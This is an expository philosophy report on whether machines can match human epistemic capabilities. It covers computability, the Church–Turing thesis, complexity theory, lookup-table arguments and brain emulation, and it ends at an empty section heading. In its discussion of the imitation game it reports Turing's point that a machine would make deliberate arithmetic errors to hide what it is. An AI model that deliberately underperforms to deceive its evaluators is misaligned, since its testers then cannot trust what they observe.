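# Whether artificial systems can match humans in all important epistemic capabilities

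## What it would mean for a machine to match human knowers

Epistemology is the part of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people gain it and when they are entitled to claim it. A machine would match humans in all important epistemic capabilities if it could do everything that matters for gaining knowledge at least as well as people do. In this report, parity is the claim that machines can do this.

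People have argued about whether machines can match humans since the first electronic computers. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, in a document that gave artificial intelligence its name. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In *Will AI Succeed?*, William Rapaport (2022) defends a more cautious version of that conjecture, that nobody currently knows a logical or mathematical reason why AI must fail. Opponents reply that theorems of logic, the complexity of the brain or the nature of understanding do make success impossible. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same sentence to make different claims, so the terms need to be defined first.

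### What counts as an epistemic capability

An epistemic capability is an ability whose exercise yields or improves knowledge, understanding or justified belief. A physician facing an outbreak of an unfamiliar illness uses several such abilities. She perceives a rash and recognises its type, infers from the dates that the patients caught the illness in the same week, and learns from the first thirty cases to spot later ones early. She weighs a colleague's report against a laboratory result and explains why the illness spreads as it does. She also decides which of a dozen open questions to spend the next month on, notices that her first theory was wrong, and finds the faulty step in her reasoning.

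Rapaport prefers the word "cognition" to "intelligence" for what AI research studies, since "intelligence" suggests high IQ scores. His list of cognitive capacities includes emotion and sensation as well as language, memory and learning, so it is wider than a list of epistemic ones. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) lists things that sceptics said no machine would ever do, and these can be sorted in a similar way. Learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new are epistemic, while falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream are not, or not obviously. Turing remarked that being unable to enjoy such a pleasure might contribute to other disabilities, and someone who thinks that good judgement depends on having a body and needs will want to draw the line between epistemic and other capacities differently.

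A system can have one epistemic capability and lack another that looks similar. An essay in Aeon contrasts choosing among hypotheses with inventing them. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, specifies how to shift confidence between theories already under consideration, but it could not have produced general relativity before Einstein thought of it. A system could therefore be excellent at weighing rival explanations but very poor at producing new ones, and testing how well it weighs them would not reveal this weakness.

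The word "important" excludes trivial capabilities, such as a mother's ability to tell which of her children is on the stairs. But it also lets defenders of parity dismiss whatever machines do badly as unimportant, and lets critics do the same with whatever machines do well. The fair approach is to list the capabilities that human inquiry depends on before looking at any machine's results.

### "All", "humans" and "can"

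The "all" in "all important epistemic capabilities" has two readings. On the weaker one, for each capability there is some machine that matches people at it, such as one program for proving theorems and another for reading X-rays. On the stronger one, a single machine matches people at all of them. The stronger claim entails the weaker, but not the reverse. Still, the two are closer than they look, because, as Turing pointed out, one digital computer can do the work of all the others if it has the right programs and enough speed and storage. A computer loaded with only the specialist programs would still lack a way to tell which program a new problem calls for, and to use what one program finds in the work of another. A physician does this when a patient's odd remark sends her back to the laboratory results. But this is also an epistemic capability, so even the weaker reading requires some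 machine that matches people at it.

"Humans" may mean the median adult, the best expert in each field or a whole scientific community. The Aeon essay notes a similar ambiguity in the term "artificial general intelligence", which some commentators apply to any system that can do things nobody explicitly trained it to do, and others reserve for systems that would surpass all humans combined. The median adult is a low standard in algebraic geometry but perhaps a high one in finding the cups in a stranger's kitchen. No person is the best expert in every field, so no person meets the second standard. A scientific community has referees, rivals, archives and generations of students, and it finds out things that no member could find out alone. If machines are to be compared with a scientific community, it seems fair to consider a community of machines too.

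"Can" may mean four things:

- logically: the idea of such a machine involves no contradiction;
- physically: the laws of nature allow someone to build it and run it;
- affordably: it would run on time, energy and money that someone actually has;
- already: existing systems do it.

A proof of logical impossibility would refute all four claims, and a working machine would establish them. The failure of this year's best system refutes only the last. Turing said he was asking about "imaginable computers", not the ones then available. Rapaport sets physical limits aside, and his thesis does not assert even logical possibility, because the absence of a known obstacle doesn't prove that none exists.

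### Producing the answer and knowing it

A machine has performance parity with people if its answers, proofs, predictions and explanations are as good as theirs. For constitutive parity, it must also be in the same kind of epistemic state, such as knowing or understanding. Turing quotes a classic statement of this stronger demand from a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson would not grant that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and "not only write it but know that it had written it".

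For some capabilities, performance parity and constitutive parity seem to coincide. Rapaport's example is a program that composes in the style of Bach, which writes music rather than simulating the writing of it, whatever one thinks of the result. Likewise, a program that prints a valid proof has produced a proof. It is less clear whether the two kinds of parity coincide for knowing and understanding. A schoolboy who recites a correct proof by heart may understand none of it, but a fuller test of his performance, such as further questions, would soon show this. The hard case is a machine whose answers never reveal a lack of understanding, however much it is questioned. Experiments can measure performance parity, but settling constitutive parity also requires a theory of what knowing and understanding consist in, and philosophers do not agree on one.

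### The clerk, the tape and the universal machine

Both sides of the dispute rely on a few results about computation, which start from an idealised person calculating by rule. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing 1936) broke such calculation into steps so small that a machine could carry them out. The resulting device, a Turing machine, has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the current state and the scanned symbol together fully determine which symbol the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

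A machine that adds one to a binary number needs only two working states. The table below simplifies one from the University of Cambridge's *Turing Machine Example Programs*. The head starts on the leftmost digit.

| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek | 0 or 1 | the same symbol | right | Seek |
| Seek | blank | blank | left | Add |
| Add | 1 | 0 | left | Add |
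| Add | 0 | 1 | none | Stop |
| Add | blank | 1 | none | Stop |

Suppose the tape starts with 1011, which is eleven in binary. In the state Seek, the head moves right past the four digits to a blank, then steps back onto the last 1. In the state Add, it changes that 1 to 0 and moves left, like carrying in school arithmetic. It does the same with the next 1, then changes the next digit from 0 to 1 and stops. The tape now reads 1100, which is twelve. No rule in the table refers to numbers. The marks stand for eleven and twelve because people read them that way, a point that critics of machine understanding emphasize.

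Since every such table is a finite list, one can write it on a tape as a string of symbols. Turing designed a machine that reads this string and then does whatever the machine with that table would do. One region of its tape holds the table, and another holds a running record of the imitated machine's state, head position and tape contents. At each step, the imitating machine finds the rule in the table that fits the latest record and writes the new record that the rule dictates. This is a universal machine, which can carry out any computation given a program and enough time and memory, and a laptop is one too, except that its memory is limited.

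Under the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following a fixed routine. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church arrived at the thesis independently in 1936, when a "computer" was a person who did this kind of calculation as a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for such a routine. It must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, and following them without error must produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil, and the work must require no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

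Most logicians accept the thesis. Every attempt to define a routine exactly has picked out the same class of functions, and nobody has found a counterexample. The usual view is that the thesis can't be proved, because it equates an informal idea with a formal one, but Saul Kripke and a few others have argued that it can. Either way, it is about the clerk and implies nothing about the physicist who decides what the clerk should calculate, though writers often quote it as if it covered every machine and every brain.

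### What no program solves, and what takes too long

Some programs finish and some run forever. No program can correctly report, for every program and every input, whether that program halts on that input. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to build another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H reports that P halts, and stops if H reports that P runs forever. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports it will do. H's report is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

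This is the halting problem. The result rules out a single method that is right about every case, and it leaves open any number of methods that are right about many cases. Nor does it favour people over machines by itself: for that, someone would have to show that people can do what H cannot. (Gödel's theorem, an earlier result about formal proof, raises the same issue.)

Other problems are solvable in principle but not in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a routine is the truth-table test, which checks whether a formula of elementary logic is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. A table for *n* variables has 2ⁿ rows, so three variables need eight rows and a hundred need about 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion rows a second would take about forty trillion years to get through the table for a hundred variables.

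Theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it with time and memory that grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as *n*² or *n*³ (a million when *n* = 100). This definition is a convention that only roughly tracks practical difficulty. A problem whose best method takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable, though the method would be useless. Intractability usually describes the worst case, so an intractable problem may still be easy in the cases that come up in practice. Nobody has found a polynomial method for the truth-table problem or proved that there isn't one. Tractability matters for parity because people and machines have limited time and memory, while computability concerns what a machine could do with unlimited resources.

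### Turing's replacement question

In 1950 Turing took up the question whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and replaced it with a game. In its first form, an interrogator communicates only by typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In a later version the machine plays against a man, and the interrogator tries to pick out the machine. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes.

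The typed messages remove looks, voice and strength from the contest, and conversation can reach almost any subject. Turing answered Jefferson's complaint by pointing out that examiners already use something like the game in oral examinations, to find out whether a candidate understands a thing or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined a sonnet-writing machine that could explain why "a winter's day" would not do in place of "a summer's day", and doubted that Jefferson would call it an easy contrivance. Turing was more careful than the Aeon essay, which takes the test to abolish the difference between appearance and reality, so that whatever can pretend to be a mind is one. He conceded that there is a mystery about consciousness, and held only that one need not solve it to answer his new question. His test therefore leaves open the constitutive question of whether the successful machine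 understands its sonnet.

The game is also a poor measure of performance parity in knowledge. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621 instead of 105721. As Turing says elsewhere in the paper, a machine that played well would make such mistakes on purpose, because fast, correct arithmetic would give it away. He also granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, so failing the game would prove little, though passing would count in the machine's favour.

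Five minutes of typed conversation in Turing's imitation game cannot show whether a machine could run an experiment, work on a problem for a year or choose a question worth that much time. The rules forbid the interrogator to demand practical demonstrations. The human opponent is just "a man", not the best expert or a community. In its final wording, the question is whether one particular digital computer could play well if it had adequate storage, suitable speed and "an appropriate programme". Because the question assumes all three, even a yes would leave open what the machine costs to run and how anyone would find the program.

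## The argument from universal computation

Many people have thought that Turing's universal machine settles, in principle, whether a computer could play the imitation game well. If one machine can carry out every computation, they reason, it can carry out whatever the human mind does. The philosopher John Searle argued against this view, which he called the "Primal Story" in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. In his version, every algorithm has a Turing machine that implements it, and a universal machine can simulate every Turing machine, so a universal machine can implement any algorithm. Young AI researchers were thrilled by the further thought that the brain might itself be a universal machine.

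That further thought doesn't follow from the mathematics before it. To get from universal machines to parity, the argument needs five premises:

1. Human cognition is computable.
2. A universal machine can run any computation.
3. The time and memory that the computation needs are available.
4. Running the computation yields the capability itself.
5. Someone can find the program.

The theory of computation supplies the second premise, through Turing's universal machine, and no other. The rest need support from elsewhere.

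The first premise can be true even if the brain does not work by computation. Rapaport (1998), in *How minds can be computational systems*, distinguishes what is computable from what something computes. An astronomer can compute the positions of the planets from Kepler's laws, but the planets need not be computing anything as they move. A person's judgements might likewise be computable even if the brain reaches them by some other process, and parity requires no more than that. The philosopher James Fetzer objected that dreams and daydreams are not algorithms. Rapaport replies that the question is whether some algorithm could produce them. Fetzer also held that people rely on rules of thumb, which can fail, whereas an algorithm always gives the right answer. But a chess program that settles for a good enough move is still running an algorithm for finding good enough moves, even if it is not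 an algorithm for finding the best one. To establish the first premise, researchers would have to produce an algorithm for each capability, or derive computability from a general theory of the brain or of physics.

Establishing the third premise would require working out how much time and memory the best program needs. The brain is encouraging evidence, since it has only about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, according to figures used by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The evidence is not conclusive, because a digital computer might need vastly more time or memory to reproduce what a different kind of physical system does.

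The fourth premise is a weak assumption if the goal is performance parity, but a strong one if the goal is constitutive parity, because a program that simulates understanding would then also have to understand.

Finding the program would establish the fifth premise directly. Natural selection produced human brains, so one search has succeeded, but it used a whole planet and took about four billion years. According to Aaronson, nobody is close to calculating from first principles whether that is a surprisingly short time. Evolution's success also doesn't show that engineers, or a program learning from data, could repeat it with a feasible amount of time and resources.

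### A thesis about clerks

The first premise does not follow from the Church–Turing thesis, which covers only the clerk's rule-following and has no bearing on whether all thinking resembles that. People often try to derive the premise from the thesis anyway, a mistake that Jack Copeland, a philosopher and Turing scholar, named the Church–Turing fallacy. Gualtiero Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, describes the fallacy as assuming that if the mind is a mechanism of some kind, computationalism follows from the thesis or from another result of Church's or Turing's. Computationalism is the view that computations inside the brain explain mental capacities.

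Copeland's *The Broad Conception of Computation* traces the mistake to the myth that Turing's 1936 paper showed that no machine of any kind can compute more than a Turing machine can. Neither Turing nor Church claimed this. Whether some physical device could compute more is a separate question, which Ord's *Hypercomputation* explores through ten hypothetical designs.

Turing himself thought that intelligence required more than following rules. In a 1948 report that Piccinini quotes, he called the ability to follow instructions "discipline" and wrote that "discipline is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence". He called the other ingredient initiative, and he set researchers the task of finding out what it is in people and trying to copy it in machines. He hoped they would succeed but did not think his theorems guaranteed it.

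Distinguished writers have made this mistake. John von Neumann argued in 1951 that a finite network of idealised neurons can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time "can compute any rule-governed input–output function". The halting problem is a counterexample to both claims. It is systematic and can be described exactly in one sentence, yet no program solves it. Piccinini points out that computers can compute only a tiny minority of functions, since there are as many programs as whole numbers but vastly more functions. In a blog post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, he reports his astonishment on opening a new encyclopedia and finding that his own entry on artificial intelligence now contained the fallacy,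 in the form of an inference from Turing's thesis to the claim that computers can reproduce mental processes.

More recently, *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi 2021) explicitly extends the thesis by replacing "computable" with "solvable", so that a Turing machine can solve anything solvable. The paper considers the objection that someone might console a sad friend without following any procedure, and replies that a problem solved by accident is not really solved. This reply seems to overlook a person who reliably consoles her friends. Her success is not an accident, and a defence of the extended thesis has to show that a procedure underlies it. Nobody has gathered evidence about consolation comparable to the evidence for the original thesis.

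### Three attempts to reach the mind from the thesis

Piccinini examines more careful arguments for the connection. One of them applies the thesis to physical systems instead of the clerk. Piccinini distinguishes a modest version of this physical thesis from a bold one. On the modest version, any device that computes can compute only what a Turing machine can. Piccinini thinks this is plausible for anything the size of a brain, but it applies to the brain only if the brain computes, so nobody can use it to show that the brain does.

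The bold version covers every physical system, whether or not it computes, and so covers brains. It is false as stated, because no Turing machine can generate a truly random process. It is also hard to repair. Physicists usually describe the world with continuous quantities, while a Turing machine works on separate symbols, and the best-known ways of extending computation to continuous quantities make far too much computable. Piccinini adds that even a true version would be a "Pyrrhic victory" for computationalism, because it would apply to stomachs as well as brains and so couldn't explain what is special about minds.

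This last complaint should trouble a psychologist more than a defender of parity, who doesn't need computation to explain anything specific to the mind. The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle asserts that a universal computing machine can simulate every finite physical system. If that is true, such a machine can simulate a brain, and the argument is no weaker because the machine can also simulate a stomach. The other objections about randomness and continuity still need an answer.

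Judson Webb argued in 1980 that people satisfy the same conditions as Turing machines. He supposed that a person has a finite number of internal states and can distinguish a finite number of states of the surroundings, and that the two together determine what the person remembers and does next. Turing had also assumed finitely many states, because a clerk with infinitely many would confuse those that were too alike. As Piccinini observes, this is a good reason to think that a clerk's instructions must be finite, but it gives no reason to think that the brain has finitely many states when its owner is not calculating. Neuroscientists regularly describe the brain with quantities that vary continuously. One could reply that noise in the brain blurs neighbouring states together, so that only finitely many make a difference. This may well be true, but showing it would require measurements of brains.

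In 1978, Daniel Dennett argued that a psychological theory cannot explain intelligence by positing a smaller intelligent agent inside the head, so its most basic parts must do only things that need no intelligence. He took these to be the steps that the Church–Turing thesis covers, which "any fool can do". Piccinini accepts the ban on inner agents but denies that the basic parts must therefore follow instructions. Valves and muscle fibres explain how the heart pumps blood, for example, though they have no intelligence and follow no instructions. Memory might have a similar explanation.

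The argument does support the inference that if the brain computes in the sense the Church-Turing thesis is about, then some Turing machine can compute whatever the brain computes. It is up to neuroscientists to find out whether the brain computes in that sense.

### Any bounded conversation fits in a table

The thesis does not establish the first premise, but there is a trivial way to make a version of that premise true. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine built to pass Turing's test. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types its next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Block argued that such a machine would be no more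 intelligent than a toaster, however well it talked, since all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

Aaronson uses the same sort of table to argue that if anything prevents computers from passing the test, it is not a limit on what is computable. People usually decide that they are dealing with another mind within seconds or minutes, so there is some limit to how much information they exchange before deciding, which he generously sets at 10²⁰ bits. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a given person would say next in each. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it would be finite, so a Turing machine could compute the person's replies by looking them up.

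The physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that human understanding goes beyond computation, replied that a computer could just as easily contain lists of false theorems, and that nobody can know which list to trust without understanding. Aaronson finds this reply unsatisfying because Penrose had offered a task that people can perform and computers cannot. If the argument now depends on what happens inside the machine, the task no longer supports it.

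However, the table covers behaviour only up to a fixed length, and many capabilities seem to have no such limit. For example, someone who can add can add a longer list than any she has seen before. The table makes the first premise trivially true of any bounded record of human behaviour, but it does not show whether the ability behind the record is computable.

### Twenty ten-digit numbers

A lookup table can be enormous even for a task as simple as addition. Computer scientist Hector Levesque's 2009 paper *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* replaces conversation with a task that is easier to analyse, in which a person in a room returns the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. Suppose the person works from a book that gives the total for every possible list of twenty such numbers. Each list has 200 digits, and each digit can take ten values, so the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than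 the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms commonly estimated to be in the observable universe.

A schoolchild does the same job with a table of the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. She adds the second number to the first, column by column, then adds the third to the result, and so on. An intermediate book could list the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. Its user would add as the child does, but treat each block of ten digits as a single digit.

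| What the book lists | Entries | Look-ups for one sum |
|---|---|---|
| every set of twenty numbers | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 |
| every pair of ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ | fewer than 40 |
| every pair of single digits | 100 | fewer than 500 |

The child takes a few hundred extra steps but needs almost none of the storage. The difference widens as the task grows. If the room has to add twenty-one numbers, the largest book must become ten billion times larger, while the child needs about two dozen more look-ups and no new entries. Levesque uses the example against Searle, arguing that even this modest behaviour requires the right mental qualities, but the comparison of storage and steps doesn't depend on that conclusion.

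A legitimate calculation can include looking things up. Šekrst and Skansi describe a child who multiplies 771 by 81 and remembers what seven times eight is along the way. All practical calculation mixes memory with procedure. The giant tables are suspicious because someone has to fill them in. Whoever wrote the largest addition book would already need a way of adding, just as Block's programmers would already need to know how to hold a conversation. Such a table stores the results of someone else's capability, so it does not help with the fifth premise, and it clearly violates the third.

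### Why efficiency matters more

If computability is so easy to achieve, arguments about what machines can do should be about the resources a computation requires, such as time and memory. Aaronson makes this case for bringing complexity theory into philosophy. Šekrst and Skansi found that philosophers had mostly ignored the field. The 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the computational theory of mind did not mention computational complexity.

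One of his best examples comes from a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to von Neumann. Hilbert had hoped for a mechanical method that would settle every mathematical question, but Gödel, Church and Turing had shown that none exists. Gödel asked instead for a method that determines whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer can do this by checking every string of up to *n* symbols, but even with a two-symbol alphabet there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000, and the stars would burn out long before it had checked them all. Gödel wrote that if a method took only about *n* or *n*² steps, machines could entirely replace the mathematician's effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

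Whether a fast method exists is still unknown, because the question is equivalent to P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Checking a proof line by line is easy, but finding one may be very hard. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it. Gödel saw that a method's existence did not settle whether machines could take over mathematics, because that depended on the method's speed.

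Efficiency also seems to be part of what people mean by knowledge. When Aaronson was writing, the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that one" picks out exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually print its digits, yet nobody would say that mathematicians knew a larger prime. He suggests that this is because there is a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but no method that anyone can prove to be fast for the second. Similarly, a person who knows Spanish can answer an open-ended range of questions in it within a reasonable time. Someone who had to search a library for a thousand years to answer them would not count as knowing the language. If this is right, a machine that produced all the right answers but took astronomically long to do so would not match humans even in performance.

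An opponent of parity can also use these points. Aaronson states the claim he thinks Penrose should have made: any program able to pass the Turing test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test. If so, nothing much better than the giant table is possible. This claim is not trivially false, unlike the claim that no program could pass at all. But Aaronson knows of no good evidence for it, and a proof looks out of reach while mathematicians cannot settle P versus NP. Programs now hold fluent conversations on ordinary computing hardware, which counts against the claim for conversations of that length and quality. Aaronson also reports a variant from the mathematician Gil Kalai, that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find, which would satisfy the third premise but not the fifth.

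Computational complexity doesn't obviously favour people either. As far as anyone can tell, the problems that theorists consider intractable are at least as hard for people as for computers. Nobody factors thousand-digit numbers by insight, for example. Aaronson does mention a puzzle on which people looked much better than computers when he wrote in 2011. A person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes unless some share. The standard programs for logical puzzles, given the same question as a long formula, tried one arrangement after another, and mathematicians have proved that large classes of such methods need exponential time to solve it. But a program that can count solves it easily. A critic who used examples like this to argue against machines would have to say exactly what kind of pattern people notice and why no efficient program could ever detect it.

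Opponents can still reply in two ways. They can reject the fourth premise by granting that a program might pass every test of performance but denying, as Searle did, that this amounts to having a mind. Or they can reject the third or the fifth by conjecturing that the program would take astronomical resources to run or to write. They cannot say that passing a test of bounded length is impossible regardless of resources.

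### Who has to prove what

In his 2022 defence of AI, Rapaport puts the burden of proof on its opponents. He defines AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. Logicians accept a proof that the halting problem is not computable, but no such proof about cognition has won the same acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence.

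The argument works well against people who infer impossibility from the failure of a particular program, or from a feeling that machines could never do such things, but it does not establish the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote in 1928 that one should expect a mechanical method for deciding which formulas of elementary logic are provable. In 1935, a supporter could have truthfully said that nobody knew a logical reason why the search should fail. The following year, Church and Turing independently showed that no such method was possible.

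Even if cognition were not computable, we might still have no proof of it. Turing could prove his theorem because the halting function has an exact definition, but nobody has an exact definition of good scientific judgement or of understanding a poem. Without such definitions, it is also hard to prove that these abilities are computable. We would expect to have no proof in either case, so the lack of one is weak evidence for both sides.

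A proof that every adequate program needs astronomical computing resources would also defeat AI for all practical purposes, even if cognition were entirely computable. This possibility does not undermine Rapaport's stated conclusion, which concerns only known obstacles. But the further claim that machines can match people requires positive evidence.

In his 1998 paper, Rapaport treats the computability of all cognition as a working hypothesis, which researchers support by devising algorithms for one ability after another. He judged that they had already done this for most reasoning, much of language, and significant parts of vision and planning. Each success is evidence that the ability it covers is computable, and a long run of successes gives some reason to expect more. But researchers may have programmed the easier abilities first, which casts doubt on any inference from those abilities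 to the rest.

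## Simulating a brain, and the objection that minds cannot be modelled

An argument from physics holds that if a computer can simulate any physical system, it can simulate a brain, and can then do whatever the brain does, whether or not anyone understands how. Because this argument doesn't go through abilities one by one, it avoids the worry that researchers have programmed only the easier ones.

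### Deutsch's principle

The general claim about physics is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the principle that a universal computing machine operating "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, proposed it in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). Finitely realizable systems include any object on which someone could do an experiment. A machine perfectly simulates such a system if, under some program, no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the machine from the system. The same preparations must lead to the same results with the same probabilities. A machine operates by finite means if it works in steps, each step involves only a finite part of the machine, and the rule for the steps has a finite description.

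A Turing machine operates by finite means, so it cannot perfectly simulate even a classical pendulum, whose angle varies continuously. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, whose memory cells can hold combinations of 0 and 1 as well as 0 or 1. It can generate truly random numbers, which answers the objection that no Turing machine can do so. But it computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, so it cannot solve the halting problem.

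Deutsch proved that this computer can perfectly simulate any system whose state space has a finite number of dimensions, which roughly means that a measurement on the system has only finitely many possible results. By applying its basic operations one after another, the computer can approximate any change in such a system as closely as one likes, but usually not exactly. To show that exact simulation is possible, Deutsch used the third law of thermodynamics, by which no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. It follows that no real system is perfectly isolated, and heat from the surroundings always adds a little randomness to its behaviour. The computer can match such a process exactly by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, among several processes that it can compute, much as a weighted average of a triangle's corners can give any point inside it.

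Deutsch wrote in 1985 that the question of whether all finite systems in nature fit this description must stay open until physicists understand the universe better. He was encouraged by the physics of black holes, which, if right, implies that the region inside any closed surface has a finite number of distinguishable states that depends on the surface's area. For a sphere ten centimetres in radius, about the size of a head, the formula gives *e* raised to the power of roughly 10⁶⁸. That number is finite, as the principle requires, but representing all those states would take a computer with about 10⁶⁸ quantum memory cells, which is impractical. A working brain surely uses only a tiny fraction of them, though the principle sets no limit on the resources a simulation may need.

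The principle is therefore a conjecture about nature, and Deutsch compared its status to that of the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, since nobody can check that all of infinitely many programs fail to simulate some object. But physicists would have to give up the principle if a well-tested physical theory contradicted it. Deutsch sounded more certain in a 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He wrote that artificial general intelligence "must be possible", because the known laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object in arbitrarily fine detail, given enough time and memory. This is weaker than perfect emulation, but it is enough for parity, because a brain whose molecules moved slightly differently would be just as good at algebra.

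Applied to minds, the argument runs as follows:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes.
3. So a universal computer can produce whatever a brain produces from the same inputs.

If the first two steps are true, human cognition is computable, a conclusion the Church–Turing thesis could not establish. The argument does not show that the computation is practical, that anyone can find the program, or that the simulated brain knows anything. An ordinary computer could need a very large amount of computation, because it can simulate a quantum system only by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. A full description of 300 two-state particles may take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Neuroscientists hope to avoid this by simulating neurons without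 quantum mechanics.

### What hypercomputation would change

Hypercomputation is any physical process that computes something no Turing machine can. Deutsch saw nothing paradoxical in the idea. A future theory might predict that a certain device reports, within a fixed time, whether any given program halts. An ordinary computer could refute the theory by finishing a program that the device had reported would run forever. If the theory passed this and many other tests, people could reasonably trust the device even where they could not check it, just as they trust pocket calculators because they believe the physics behind the design. In a later talk, *Physics, Philosophy and Quantum Technology*, Deutsch argued that nothing in mathematics singles out the computable functions, which are special only because the laws of physics allow machines that compute them.

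In 1980 Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, identified assumptions about the laws of physics that would rule out hypercomputation. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) restates them: the laws are the same at every place and time, a finite region has only a finite number of possible states, influences travel at a limited speed, and everything outside some finite region starts in a resting state.

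Gandy's proof divides space into equal cubes. Each cube is in one of a finite number of states, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of the cubes near it. Since the laws are the same everywhere, a single finite table covers every cube at every moment. A clerk with this table could work out the future of the whole system step by step, just as he could follow the table of a Turing machine. The proof needs every assumption. If the laws could vary from place to place, for example, cube number *i* might flip its contents exactly when program number *i* halts, and anyone could solve the halting problem by looking at the cubes.

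Quantum theory contradicts Gandy's assumption about finite states, because even a two-state particle can be in a continuum of combinations of its two states. The physicist Michael Nielsen noticed that the usual postulates of the theory permit an operation that flips a bit exactly when program number *i* halts, so these postulates alone do not imply the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Arrighi and Dowek repair Gandy's theorem by assuming instead that a measurement on a finite region has a finite number of possible results. They also restrict the numbers that may appear in the description of a state, because the decimals of a single unrestricted number could encode the solution to the halting problem. They prove that a quantum world meeting these assumptions is computable, but physicists have yet to find out whether our world meets them.

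If brains relied on hypercomputation, no program for an ordinary computer could match everything they do. Penrose believes they do rely on it. The philosopher David Chalmers has pointed out that even then, people might build artificial devices that use the same process, so artificial systems could match humans even though ordinary computers could not. Nobody has found such a process in a brain or anywhere else, and Deutsch says that most researchers in quantum computation share his doubt that hypercomputation explains what is distinctive about human brains.

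### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives an argument that relies less on fundamental physics. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as the average human. By "emulation" he means simulating the internal processes of a brain in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
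2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

"Before long" means within centuries, and things that might prevent AI include wars, bans and lack of interest. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

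Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be one, so it would be odd if the brain were not. Anyone who denies that the brain is a machine probably has to hold that something non-physical affects it. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. His conclusion therefore concerns only matching the average person's performance, but the same reasoning applies to exceptional brains. An emulation of an outstanding mathematician's brain should be an outstanding mathematician, and people could run a thousand emulations as a research institute.

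Chalmers gives two arguments for the second premise. The first, which is also Deutsch's, is that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can simulate any machine made of them. This argument does not support the words "before long". The second is that biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living systems, with no limit in sight. This argument extrapolates from a trend, so the actual record of brain emulation matters.

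### How far brain emulation has come

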